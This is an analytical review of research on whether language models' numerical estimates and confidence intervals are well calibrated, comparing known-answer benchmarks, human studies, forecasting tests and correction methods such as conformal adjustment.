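Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for estimates and 95% intervals on 400 questions whose answers they had computed from real data. They drew 100 questions from each of four sources: a personality survey, the US health survey NHANES, international health statistics, and job-market data from the website Glassdoor. One question asked what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. Nine of the models were reasoning models, which generate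 intermediate text before answering. The researchers ran these at up to three levels of effort, and the level made no consistent difference to coverage.

The 95% intervals contained the recorded answer between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort level. Chance can't explain the gap, because the standard error for 400 questions is at most 2.5 percentage points. Errors in the answer key could explain even the smallest shortfall only if more than half of the recorded answers were wrong.

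The recorded answers contain sampling error, but far too little to explain the models' low coverage. If a survey of 500 people puts a percentage at about 40%, the standard error is 2.2 points. Intervals that extend 5 points either side of a model's estimate, and contain the true percentage exactly 95% of the time, would still contain the survey's figure about 86% of the time. The models' errors were much larger than the surveys'. Even Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most accurate, had a median error of about 23%, so for a true figure of 40%, a typical estimate would be about 31% or 49%.

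Many intervals were also centered in the wrong place. The models tended to predict low percentages for common conditions. On the NHANES questions that asked for a percentage, the median prediction was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%.

Larger models had higher coverage than smaller ones in the same family. Claude Opus 4.5 had 42.6% coverage, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.2 had 20.0%, compared with 14.8% for the smaller models in its family. This doesn't necessarily mean that the larger models judge their own uncertainty better, because smaller errors raise coverage even if the intervals are no wider. Haiku's median error was about 90%, roughly four times that of Opus.

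Unanswered questions complicate these comparisons. Haiku failed to give a valid interval for about 25% of the questions and Opus for about 2%. Opus would still have higher coverage over all the questions, 42% against 32%, even if every missing Haiku interval had contained the truth and every missing Opus interval had not. In the GPT-5 family, GPT-5.2 left 12% to 17% of the questions unanswered, depending on the effort level, and the smaller models left 14% to 34%. Those missing answers could easily erase the family's smaller gap of 5 points.

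DeepSeek-Reasoner's results show how much a model's measured error can depend on which questions it answers. At the lowest effort setting, it often used its entire 2,000-token budget on reasoning and returned no answer. It gave valid answers to only about 45 of the 400 questions, with a median error of 5.9%. At the highest setting, it answered all 400, with a median error of 24.2%. Hobor and colleagues attribute such differences to the questions answered at low effort being easier.

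Most of the other invalid replies were refusals or requests for clarification, and some of those requests may have been reasonable. One question asked what percentage of people from Germany are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" without saying what score counts as "extremely high." A model that answers anyway should give an interval wide enough to allow for different definitions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median error of 80% to 89%, about twice that of GPT-4.1, an older model without extended reasoning. This suggests that some answers went wrong for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. The cause could be a mix-up between percentages and fractions, or a fault in the program that extracted the numbers. If so, the lowest coverage figures exaggerate the models' overconfidence, though even the best models' 95% intervals missed the true value more than half of the time.

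### Statistics unlikely to have been published

Health agencies publish smoking rates, so a model's training data may include the answer to a question about those rates. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) designed the *OPENESTIMATE* benchmark to make memorized answers less useful. They took a large dataset, chose up to three conditions at random, and averaged some quantity over the records that met them. For example, they asked for the average weight of US adults with diabetes whose blood mercury level is within a given range. A model may have learned about diabetes and body weight in general, but its training data is unlikely to include that average.

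The benchmark has 178 such statistics, of which 74 come from NHANES, 61 from PitchBook (a database of company finance), and 43 from Glassdoor. Nineteen are averages with no conditions, and someone may well have published them. The other 159 have at least one condition.

To avoid trivial variations, the researchers kept a group only if its average differed from the overall average by at least 5% and by more than one standard error. This filter probably makes the benchmark somewhat harder than it should be. A small group can pass because its sample happened to be unusual, so the recorded averages tend to be more extreme than the true ones. Even if a model estimated the true averages well, its intervals would miss the recorded averages more often than their stated confidence level implies.

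Renda and colleagues asked for a probability distribution instead of a range. The model chose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and supplied its parameters. The researchers stressed in the prompt that the distribution should describe uncertainty about the average, not the spread among individual people or companies.

If the distributions were calibrated, a quarter of the true values would fall below their 25th percentiles. For every family of models, more than a quarter did, so the models tended to overestimate. On the PitchBook questions, more than a quarter of the values also fell above the 75th percentiles, as happens when distributions are too narrow.

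The models' distributions were too narrow on PitchBook and somewhat too narrow on NHANES, but too wide on Glassdoor. On PitchBook, only 80% of the true values fell within about three standard deviations of the mean, even for the best models. For a normal distribution, three standard deviations should contain 99.7% of the values, and 1.28 should be enough for 80%.

The Glassdoor forecasts were poor despite their wider distributions. Renda and colleagues compared each model's CRPS, which penalizes both error and spread, with that of a simple estimate based on five randomly chosen records. OpenAI's o4-mini did about as well as the simple estimate on PitchBook (its score was 1.01 times as large) and slightly worse on NHANES (1.17 times). On Glassdoor its score was 2.42 times as large, so five job postings gave a much better estimate than the model did.

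Hobor and colleagues also used Glassdoor data but found intervals that were much too narrow in every subject. The two groups used different models and questions, and one asked for ranges while the other asked for distributions, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. OpenEstimate also had only 43 Glassdoor questions, so a coverage rate near 80% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

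The OpenEstimate results are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, are well behind current ones. The method of generating questions will stay useful longer, since anyone with a large dataset can use it to make new questions for a new model.

### How people do on similar tests

People also tend to give intervals that are too narrow, and psychologists have studied this since the 1960s. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1969), Alpert and Raiffa asked untrained people to estimate quantities they didn't know. For each quantity, participants gave several points on a probability distribution, including the values they thought the true answer had a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. Half of the true answers should have fallen between those two values, but only about a third did.

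*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed this experiment and many later ones. It found that 20% to 50% of true values typically fell outside people's 98% ranges. In one experiment from 1973, participants saw past figures for each quantity, such as eight years of the consumer price index. For 11 of the 14 questions, the answer lay between the lowest and highest past figures, but participants' 98% ranges still failed to contain the answer 42% of the time.

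The way researchers ask for an interval can greatly affect how often it contains the answer. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked people questions such as what year a hot air balloon first flew. When people gave an 80% range directly, it contained the answer 39% of the time. When they instead gave a value they were 90% sure the answer exceeded and, in a separate question, a value they were 90% sure it fell below, the resulting range contained the answer 57% of the time, although both methods should produce the same interval.

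In a 1975 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, one group of students named the endpoints of ranges meant to contain the answer 98% of the time, but 34% of the answers fell outside them. Another group saw particular values and judged how likely the answer was to exceed each one. Only 5% of the answers fell outside the 98% ranges calculated from those judgments. The values may have helped by hinting at the rough size of the answer, as when a question asks whether Canada has more than 25 million people.

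Knowing more about a subject doesn't necessarily raise coverage. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% intervals usually contain the truth 30% to 60% of the time. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% intervals on 40 questions, half about the university and half about the technology industry, and told them to expect about four misses. Each group's intervals were closer to the truth on its own subject but also narrower, so coverage stayed about the same. In the Claude family, by contrast, the more accurate model had much higher coverage.

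Some weather forecasters do far better. In two experiments from the 1970s, their 75% intervals for the next day's high temperature contained the actual temperature 73% and 79% of the time. These forecasters predict the same quantity regularly and see the outcome a day later. But experience with weather isn't always enough. In another study, participants forecast temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead, and their 98% ranges missed the actual value about 30% of the time.

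| Source | Who gave the intervals | Level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 63% |
| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 64% |
| Hobor and colleagues | Eleven language models | 95% | 9–44% |
| Alpert and Raiffa | Untrained people | 50% | about 33% |
| Soll and Klayman | People asked for a range | 80% | 39% |
| McKenzie and colleagues, on earlier studies | People, including some experts | 90% | 30–60% |
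| Lichtenstein and colleagues, on earlier studies | Mostly untrained people | 98% | 50–80% |
| Lichtenstein and colleagues, on two experiments | Weather forecasters | 75% | 73% and 79% |

The questions differ too much for the table to show whether people or language models are better calibrated. People do seem to widen their ranges at higher confidence levels. In the 1975 experiment, students who named endpoints gave 50% ranges that contained the truth 42% of the time and 98% ranges that contained it 66% of the time. But they gave both ranges for the same question, so the 98% range was bound to be wider, whereas GPT-4o-mini received each level in a separate prompt.

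### Memorized answers, question choice and wrong keys

A few hundred questions with known answers are enough to refute a claim of 95% coverage for a particular model, prompt and set of questions. Good coverage would be harder to interpret, because the model may have memorized many of the answers. Suppose a model has memorized 40% of the answers and always includes them in its intervals, while its other intervals contain the truth half the time. Its measured coverage would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, but its coverage on new questions would be 50%.

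Memorization can also lower coverage. If a model has memorized a smoking rate from a different year or survey, it may give a very narrow interval around that figure that excludes the correct rate. A model that had never seen a figure might have given a wider interval that contained it.

The choice of questions can reverse the result. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave eleven models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to predict the age at death and state how likely the prediction was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the actual probabilities from US government life tables, so they didn't have to wait for outcomes or rely on a small sample.

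For predictions within one year, the models gave an average 34.2% chance of success, when the actual chance was 9.6%. For predictions within 20 years, they gave 80.5%, when the actual chance was 92.0%. The models would therefore look badly overconfident in a test that used only the one-year range, and underconfident in a test that used only the 20-year range. This test fixed the width of the range and asked for a probability, so it doesn't directly show what would happen if the models chose the width. The models may also have seen the life tables in training.

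Experiments in which people chose the width show a similar effect. In a 1974 study that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, people gave ranges that should have contained the truth a third of the time. Coverage was 23% for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that a test with only a few questions may happen to include many that mislead most people, and they recommend using many questions. More questions help only if they represent the subjects that users will ask about, because coverage on country populations is little guide to coverage on the ages of famous people.

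Errors in the answer key can raise measured coverage if a model has learned the same errors. Epstein and colleagues took their questions and answers from a public online repository, which may be in some models' training data. A model that had memorized the repository's wrong answer for the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, 10¹³, would score a hit, while a model that did the arithmetic correctly would score a miss.

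## Language models' forecasts scored after the outcome

Researchers can avoid most of the memorization problem by asking language models about outcomes that nobody knew when developers collected the training data. Qin and Andriushchenko asked models to forecast numbers from the news, and every model's intervals contained the outcome less often than claimed. Vivalt found that newer models came close to the claimed rate when forecasting the results of economics experiments. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, tested models on simulated worlds and found that their intervals contained the outcome far less often than claimed.

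Some leakage can remain because a developer's stated training cutoff may be wrong, or because researchers may present a result at a seminar months before they publish it. Lee and colleagues mention that a model searching the live web may find later pages even when the search has a date limit. Some questions that look like forecasts also have answers that people already know. Leakage usually raises coverage, so it is a bigger concern when coverage looks good than when it falls short.

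### Numbers in the news

Qin and Andriushchenko built QuantSightBench from 1,000 questions about quantities in news articles, with outcomes dated from September 2025 to January 2026. About a quarter concern business, finance and technology, and the rest cover topics such as politics, transport, crime and sports. All 11 models tested had documented training cutoffs before September 2025. Before giving a 90% interval, each model could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025. A live search engine could have returned later articles.

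No model reached 90% coverage. These are the results for eight of them:

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Gemini's intervals missed about twice as often as claimed, and DeepSeek's nearly four times as often. Some questions may be about the same news story, but even if the 1,000 questions carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, 79 hits out of 100 would be enough to reject the 90% claim.

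Leakage probably makes these figures too high. One sample question is how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide each year by 2035. They agreed on $300 billion in November 2024, before the article collection begins. Another is how many deaths from a June 2025 Air India crash would be confirmed by October, and news reports had given the figure of 260 by that summer. If a fifth of the questions were like these, and Gemini's intervals contained the answers to all of them, its coverage on the other questions would be about 74%.

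The choice of questions could also bias the results the other way. Journalists are more likely to report a record high or an unexpected loss than an ordinary figure. Numbers that make the news may therefore fall outside even well-calibrated intervals more than 10% of the time. The benchmark gives no way to measure this effect.

Coverage was lower for larger quantities. For true values between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. For values above 100,000, most were below 65% and several were below 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble judging scale.

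That may be right, but the pattern could have other causes. Small values are often counts, and an interval from 2 to 5 contains four of the ten whole numbers from 1 to 10. Large values are more often revenues or populations, where an interval can miss by a few percent. The researchers also grouped questions by the true value, which nobody knows when forecasting. A group of large outcomes will include some that turned out surprisingly large, so even a calibrated forecaster could have low coverage there. Grouping by each model's median forecast would avoid this problem.

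Mistakes about units could also contribute. GPT-5.4's average interval score, computed on logarithms, was 7.32. On that scale, an interval that misses the true value by a factor of 2 adds about 14 points to a question's score, and one that misses by a factor of 1,000, as when a model confuses thousands with millions, adds about 138. Five thousandfold misses per 100 questions would produce most of the average.

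Coverage was also lower when models searched for more rounds, falling from about 86% after one round to 65% after five. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because models search more when a question is hard, not because searching makes forecasts worse. This is plausible, since models generally did better with the search tool than without it in a separate comparison. But the figures combine all the models, so coverage would also fall if the weaker models searched more. Reading more articles might also make a model overconfident on some questions. Researchers could separate these explanations by assigning the number of searches at random.

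For every model, intervals tended to be wider where the forecast was further from the truth. This suggests that the models gave wider intervals for harder questions, but the researchers divided both the width and the error by the true value, which weakens the evidence. Suppose a model always forecasts 100, with an interval of 90 to 110. If the truth is 100, the relative width is 0.2 and the relative error is zero. If the truth is 10, they rise to 2 and 9, although the interval is the same.

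### Results of economics experiments

The models Vivalt tested forecast from the registered plans alone, without a search tool. Each model was given only questions from papers whose results first appeared after its reported training cutoff. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 forecast all 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had 1,386 questions from 32 papers, and GPT-6 Astra had 862 from 21.

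The 80% intervals from five of the models contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the reported results. GPT-5.1's intervals contained 65.3%, and it was the only model for which Vivalt could reject the hypothesis of 80% coverage. The models also tended to give wider intervals for the effects they predicted less accurately.

Because good coverage could come from leaked results, Vivalt screened the papers in three stages. The first two were finding the date when each paper's results became public and checking companion papers, seminar abstracts, CVs and news stories for earlier disclosures. If any result from an experiment had appeared too early, Vivalt excluded the whole paper. In one case, a preprint had reported on one of an experiment's treatments, but not the one in question.

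Finally, Vivalt asked the models whether they recalled any of the results. They reported none for the papers that had passed the first two stages, but recognized some results from papers Vivalt had excluded. This suggests the check can detect leakage, though a model may use something it has learned without recognizing it.

Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had forecast most accurately, up to half of the sample, and the models still beat a simple benchmark. That test measures the size of the errors, so it doesn't directly address coverage. But a small leak wouldn't change the coverage results much. If a tenth of the papers had leaked and a model's intervals always contained those papers' results, 80% coverage overall would mean about 78% on the rest.

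Vivalt's instruction to allow for sampling error probably helped, because a model can estimate that error from the planned number of participants. If an experiment compares two groups of 200 people each, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.1 standard deviations of the outcome, so even a forecaster who knew the true effect would need an 80% interval about 0.26 standard deviations wide.

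Much of the variation the models had to predict was sampling error. It accounted for about 39% of GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error on results with known standard errors. The good coverage therefore partly reflects a kind of uncertainty that can be calculated, which is absent from a question about next year's silver supply.

### Why 36 papers are too few

Failing to reject 80% coverage is weak evidence that coverage is 80%, because each model's figure is an average of at most 36 hit rates, one per paper. If we assume that these rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across papers, the average has a margin of error of about 8 points with 36 papers and 11 points with 21. For a model with a true coverage of 72%, the test would then fail to reject 80% coverage about half the time with 36 papers and more than two-thirds of the time with 21.

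In GPT-6 Astra's sample, 611 of the 862 questions come from three papers. Testing several models adds little information, because they all forecast results from largely the same papers. If those results were unusually predictable, every model would look better calibrated than it is.

Under the same assumption, however, a model whose 80% intervals contained the result only 60% of the time would almost certainly fail with 36 papers. Vivalt's data are therefore consistent with both good calibration and moderate overconfidence, but not with shortfalls as large as those on many known-answer questions.

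### Simulated worlds

Researchers can keep outcomes out of the training data by simulating a world and keeping it private. Lee and colleagues used FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. They ran eight games with computer-controlled players and paused each one at turn 60. Twenty-four language models then read a report on each game and answered 300 numerical questions, such as how many cities a civilization would have at turn 90. For each question they gave several percentiles, including the 5th and the 95th, which form a 90% interval.

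The researchers then continued each game 1,000 times with different random numbers. With these replays, a tester can measure the coverage of a single interval. Suppose a model forecasts 12 to 20 cities. If 620 of the 1,000 replays end in that range, the interval's coverage is about 62%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. A real-world forecast has only one outcome, which the interval either contains or misses. The replays also show how likely each outcome was, so a tester can tell whether a miss was bad luck or a poor forecast.

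The 90% intervals contained between 22% and 77% of the replay values, depending on the model. The forecasts were often too low as well as too narrow. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 55.8% of the time on average, when they should have done so at most 25% of the time. Many questions were about counts of events that had hardly begun by turn 60, such as city captures, and the models underestimated how common these would become.

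A simple forecast based on how the other games had developed was far more accurate than any language model's, with an error score of 0.070 against 0.402 for the best model (lower is better). The comparison isn't entirely fair because the language models hadn't seen the other games, but it shows that experience of a few games would have been enough to make much better forecasts.

The models also had less information than the simulator, because the replays start from the full saved game, which contains details that the report leaves out. Exact forecasts were therefore impossible, but over many games a calibrated forecaster would still reach 90% by giving intervals wide enough to allow for the missing details. With only eight games, luck could move the average away from 90%, but luck alone is unlikely to explain why all 24 models fell short, some reaching only a fraction of the claimed rate.

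Lee and colleagues ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting and put up to 20 numerical questions in a prompt. An earlier run with one question per prompt gave somewhat better forecasts, with an average error score of 0.524 instead of 0.648. The coverage figures may therefore understate how well the same models could do with more reasoning or fewer questions per prompt.

*ForecastBench-Sim: A Simulated-World Forecasting Benchmark* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes an earlier version of the benchmark, which continued each game only once. Nine models answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so they could read the reports. But at the longest horizons, about half of the outcomes for civilizations' treasuries fell below the forecast 10th percentile. Those forecasts were too high, while the later study's were mostly too low, so shifting every interval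 in the same direction would make some of them worse.

### Growth that may stop

More capable models don't always give better intervals. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models the early part of simulated epidemics, in which cases grew exponentially until a public health measure reduced them. Models that scored higher on general benchmarks gave worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and forecast quality. The correlation was +0.61 when cases grew linearly before a similar drop, so the drop alone can't explain the result.

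The more capable models identified the exponential growth and raised their upper percentiles to follow it, but hardly changed their lower percentiles. In a test on Brazilian inflation from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices, but then gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

This seems at first to conflict with the later finding that upper percentiles were too low. Lee and colleagues found the problem even in the historical measles data that Merrill and colleagues had used. At 20 weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded the forecast 75th percentile 82.3% of the time.

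Both findings can be true, because one is based on the number of misses and the other on their size. Suppose ten districts each have 100 cases, and a model's 90th percentile is 60 in nine of them and 10,000 in the tenth. The outcome exceeds the forecast in nine districts, so the percentiles are usually too low. But the pinball loss is 0.9 × 40 = 36 for each of the nine low forecasts, or 324 together, and 0.1 × 9,900 = 990 for the high one. A more capable model could have fewer outcomes above its upper percentile and still get a worse average score because of a few very large overestimates.

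Yes-or-no questions can hide this problem. When Merrill and colleagues used the same forecasts to judge whether a quantity would pass a single threshold, the more capable models no longer looked worse. For example, forecasts of 10,000 cases and 10 million cases both count as a "yes" if the question is whether there will be more than 1,000. A good record on yes-or-no forecasts is therefore little evidence that a model's intervals are reliable.

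### Why the results differ

Vivalt requested 80% intervals and the other two studies requested 90% intervals, but this difference can't explain the better results on economics experiments. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on the news questions were normally distributed and its intervals well centered, 80% intervals from the same forecasts would have contained about 67% of outcomes. Qin and Andriushchenko also requested 80% intervals from three models, and all three models' intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes.

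Three models appear in two of the studies, which helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the task. Again assuming normal errors and centered intervals, coverage can be converted into the width of the intervals as a share of the width they needed:

| Model | Task | Level | Coverage | Width as a share of width needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | News | 90% | 74.6% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | Experiments | 80% | 65.3% | 73% |
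| Claude Opus 4.6 | News | 90% | 73.6% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Experiments | 80% | 74.7–82.9% | 89–107% |
| GPT-5.5 | Experiments | 80% | 74.7–82.9% | 89–107% |
| GPT-5.5 | FreeCiv | 90% | 22–77% | 17–73% |

The ranges for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 cover the whole group of models each belongs to. In FreeCiv, some of the shortfall in coverage comes from intervals that were in the wrong place, so the last row overstates how narrow the intervals were.

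The newer models in Vivalt's study cannot fully explain its better results, so the task must matter too. GPT-5.1 was about equally overconfident on news and on experiments, but Opus 4.6 did much better on experiments. If it had been as overconfident on experiments as on news, its 80% intervals would have contained only about 62% of the experimental results. GPT-5.5 also did better on experiments than in FreeCiv, where even newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell short too. Differences in reasoning effort could account for part of the gap, since Vivalt ran Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort.

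Economics experiments differ from news questions in several ways that could help:

- **Context.** A study plan describes the treatment, the participants and the outcome in detail. Vivalt found that models tended to forecast experiments with longer plans more accurately. But detail isn't enough by itself, since the FreeCiv reports were detailed too.
- **Scale.** Most treatment effects are a fraction of a standard deviation, and economists have published thousands of them. News questions range from percentages to figures in the millions.
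- **Units.** Vivalt checked for forecasts in the wrong units and converted them without looking at the results. A similar mistake on a news question would usually count as a miss.
- **Target.** Reported effects include sampling error, whose size the models could estimate from the plan.

The existing data can't show which of these matters most, because the two studies differ in all of them at once. Researchers could separate them by changing one at a time. For example, they could give a model either the full plan of an experiment or a one-paragraph summary, include the participant numbers in both, and check whether its intervals widen enough with the summary to maintain the same coverage.

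## Experiments that try to correct language models' intervals

Researchers have tried to correct language models' overly narrow intervals by rewording the request, giving the model more time or information, adjusting the bounds afterward, and training the model differently. For the ranges that models write, only conformal correction has so far brought coverage close to the stated level, and the corrected intervals are often very wide.

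### Naming a level

A request for a range with no percentage doesn't specify how often the range should contain the truth. Qin and Andriushchenko compared such requests with requests for 90% intervals on their news questions. Asking for 90% intervals raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 68.2% to 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 67.0% to 73.6%. Interval scores also improved, from 11.4 to 7.3 for GPT-5.4 and from 10.7 to 7.0 for Opus. If GPT-5.4's errors were normally distributed and its intervals well centered, naming the level made the intervals about 16% wider, and they would have needed to be another 42% wider to reach 90% coverage.

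The researchers also asked GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. All three models gave wider intervals at higher levels, but coverage always fell short of the requested level, and the gap grew as the level rose. This means that the models widen their intervals too little when a user asks for more certainty. If the intervals were instead 70% as wide as they should be at every level, the gap would shrink from 17 points at 80% to 12 points at 95%. Asking for a 99% interval is therefore an unreliable way to get 90% coverage.

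Soll and Klayman found that the form of the question matters a great deal for people. Renda and colleagues asked language models either for the parameters of a distribution or, after a list of relevant facts and possible biases, for five percentiles. Neither the form of the question nor the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a question) had much effect on GPT-4o or o4-mini, though newer models may respond differently.

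### More reasoning and more information

Qin and Andriushchenko measured the coverage of the models' 90% intervals at different levels of reasoning effort, using news questions that came with some background information.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |
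| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

With 1,000 questions, Opus 4.5's seven-point gain is too large to be chance, but GPT-5.1's peak at medium effort could easily be noise. Even the best of these figures is more than 11 points below 90%.

In Hobor and colleagues' test on population statistics, more reasoning effort made intervals wider relative to the estimates but didn't consistently raise coverage. GPT-5.2's median error did fall, from about 71% at low effort to 37% at high effort. The two studies used different models, but the questions may explain more of the difference, because a model can reason about background information in a prompt but can't use reasoning to produce a survey result it never learned.

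Letting models search for missing information has also had mixed results. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, access to a news archive helped weaker models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 most. With the archive, coverage was 74.6% for GPT-5.1 and 68.0% for Sonnet 4.5, each lower than any of that model's three figures in the table. This fits the suggestion that extra reading can make a model overconfident.

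Hobor and colleagues gave four models live web search on up to 100 of their questions. Search brought the estimate closer to the recorded answer only 39.8% of the time. Median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.2's fell by about half, though that drop could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that search harms models that are already accurate. That doesn't fit Sonnet, whose median percentage error on the full set of questions was about 80%, higher than GPT-5.2's at the same effort. The models may instead have found published figures for a different year or population than the one in the question. The experiment measured errors but not coverage, so the effect of search on the intervals is unknown.

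How a model combines evidence may matter as much as how much it finds. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had models judge each piece of evidence separately, then combined the judgments with a formula. For a numerical question, the procedure starts with a prior distribution, based on past data where possible. The model reads one article at a time and extracts a value, and the procedure assigns that value a standard deviation based on the strength of the evidence. For example, if the prior is 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and an article points to 110 with the same standard deviation, the combined forecast is 105 with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the formula then counted an article repeating the first as independent evidence, the standard deviation would fall to 5.8 even though the forecast had gained no new information, so LEAP keeps only one article from each original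 source.

LEAP improved a scaled version of the CRPS, where lower is better, for all five models tested, compared with a single prompt containing the same evidence. The improvement was smallest for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.259 to 0.258) and largest for GPT-5.4-mini (0.541 to 0.020). Part of it may come from a rule that discards any value more than four standard deviations from a prior based on past data, which would catch many mistakes about units. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the resulting intervals contained the outcome.

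### The truncated-belief hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation for why asking for a higher confidence level barely changed coverage on FermiEval. They hypothesize that the model's knowledge implies a full probability distribution for the answer, but that each time a user asks, the model works with only a slice of it. The slice starts at a random point and holds a share β of the total probability, and the model treats it as the whole distribution.

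A 90% interval then contains 90% of the slice, and so only 0.9 × β of the full distribution. If the full distribution is itself calibrated, coverage at any level is the level multiplied by β, and it can never exceed β, however high a level the user requests. The average coverage of 99% intervals on FermiEval was about 65%, which suggests a β of roughly 0.65. The hypothesis then gives these predictions for GPT-4o-mini:

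| Level | Predicted coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 95% | 61.8% | 59% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 64% |

The fit is fair, but a model whose ranges contained the truth 62% of the time, whatever the requested confidence level, would fit at least as well.

If the hypothesis is right, there is a simple remedy that doesn't require knowing β. The user asks the same question many times, then takes the 5th percentile of all the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of all the upper bounds. With a β of 0.65, each lower bound falls somewhere between the 3.25th and the 38.25th percentile of the full distribution, with every position equally likely. The point one-twentieth of the way along that range is

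3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5

so the 5th percentile of the lower bounds is also the 5th percentile of the full distribution. The same reasoning works for the upper bounds and for any other β.

Epstein and colleagues prove that this estimator converges to the right bounds as the number of queries grows, but the proof assumes the hypothesis. They report no experiment that tests the hypothesis or the estimator. The hypothesis would be easy to test, because it implies that the bounds vary widely when a user repeats a question. If a model with 65% coverage gave nearly the same range every time, the hypothesis would be wrong for that model, and pooling its answers would not help.

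Even if the hypothesis is correct, the estimator recovers only what the model's knowledge implies. When that knowledge is misleading, as it seems to be for the health statistics that models tended to underestimate, the pooled interval would still miss the true value too often.

### Token probabilities and conformal correction

Epstein and colleagues also tested intervals built from token probabilities. They asked GPT-4o-mini for a single power of ten and read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. Coverage rose from 63% to 85% for 90% intervals, from 59% to 89% for 95% intervals, and from 64% to 90% for 99% intervals.

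Coverage improved a lot, but the 99% intervals still missed the truth ten times as often as claimed. At the 90% level the interval score got worse, which means the added width outweighed the reduction in penalties for misses. The researchers could test only GPT-4o-mini, because the other two companies' interfaces didn't provide enough probabilities. The method also suits Fermi questions unusually well, because a power of ten, unlike most quantities, usually fits in one token.

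The same study applied conformal correction to the ranges the models wrote. It used the score from conformalized quantile regression, so the correction moves each bound outward by the same number of powers of ten for every question. With 500 calibration questions, coverage on the other 500 came close to the nominal level for all three models. GPT-4o-mini's interval scores under each method were as follows (lower is better).

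| Level | Range as written | Token probabilities | Conformal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Averaged over the three models, conformal correction lowered the score by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% for the 99% level, which matches GPT-4o-mini alone.)

The corrected intervals are still too wide for most purposes. At the 90% level, a miss adds 20 points to the score for each power of ten between the interval and the truth. If exactly a tenth of the intervals miss, the average score equals the average width plus twice the average distance of a miss. Even if the misses were five powers of ten away on average, a score of 20.8 would mean that the average interval spans about 11 powers of ten.

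Hobor and colleagues also brought coverage close to the nominal level, 95%, for most combinations of model, effort and dataset. Their questions mixed percentages with quantities in the thousands, so moving every bound by a fixed amount made no sense. They divided each error by the width of the model's own interval, found the threshold q for these ratios, and reported

estimate ± q × original width

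The thresholds (q) were typically between 2 and 5. The researchers' formula extends the new interval q original widths on each side of the estimate, which makes it 4 to 10 times as wide as the original, although they describe it as two to five times wider. For example, if a model estimates a smoking rate of 31% with an interval of 28% to 34%, the corrected interval with a q of 5 runs from 1% to 61%. The researchers don't report interval scores, so it is unclear whether the added coverage justified the extra width.

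Their calibration sets were also very small. They calibrated each combination separately, using 30% of at most 100 answers, and flagged groups with fewer than 15 calibration cases as insufficient. But a finite interval needs at least 19 calibration cases to guarantee 95% coverage. If the software uses the largest of 15 ratios, expected coverage is 15/16, or 93.8%.

That shortfall is minor. Sensitivity to single errors is a bigger problem. Even with 30 cases, the rule uses the largest ratio in each group, so one odd answer or error in the answer key could make all of that group's intervals far too wide. With 15 cases, long-run coverage also has a 21% chance of being below 90%, compared with 4% for 30 cases.

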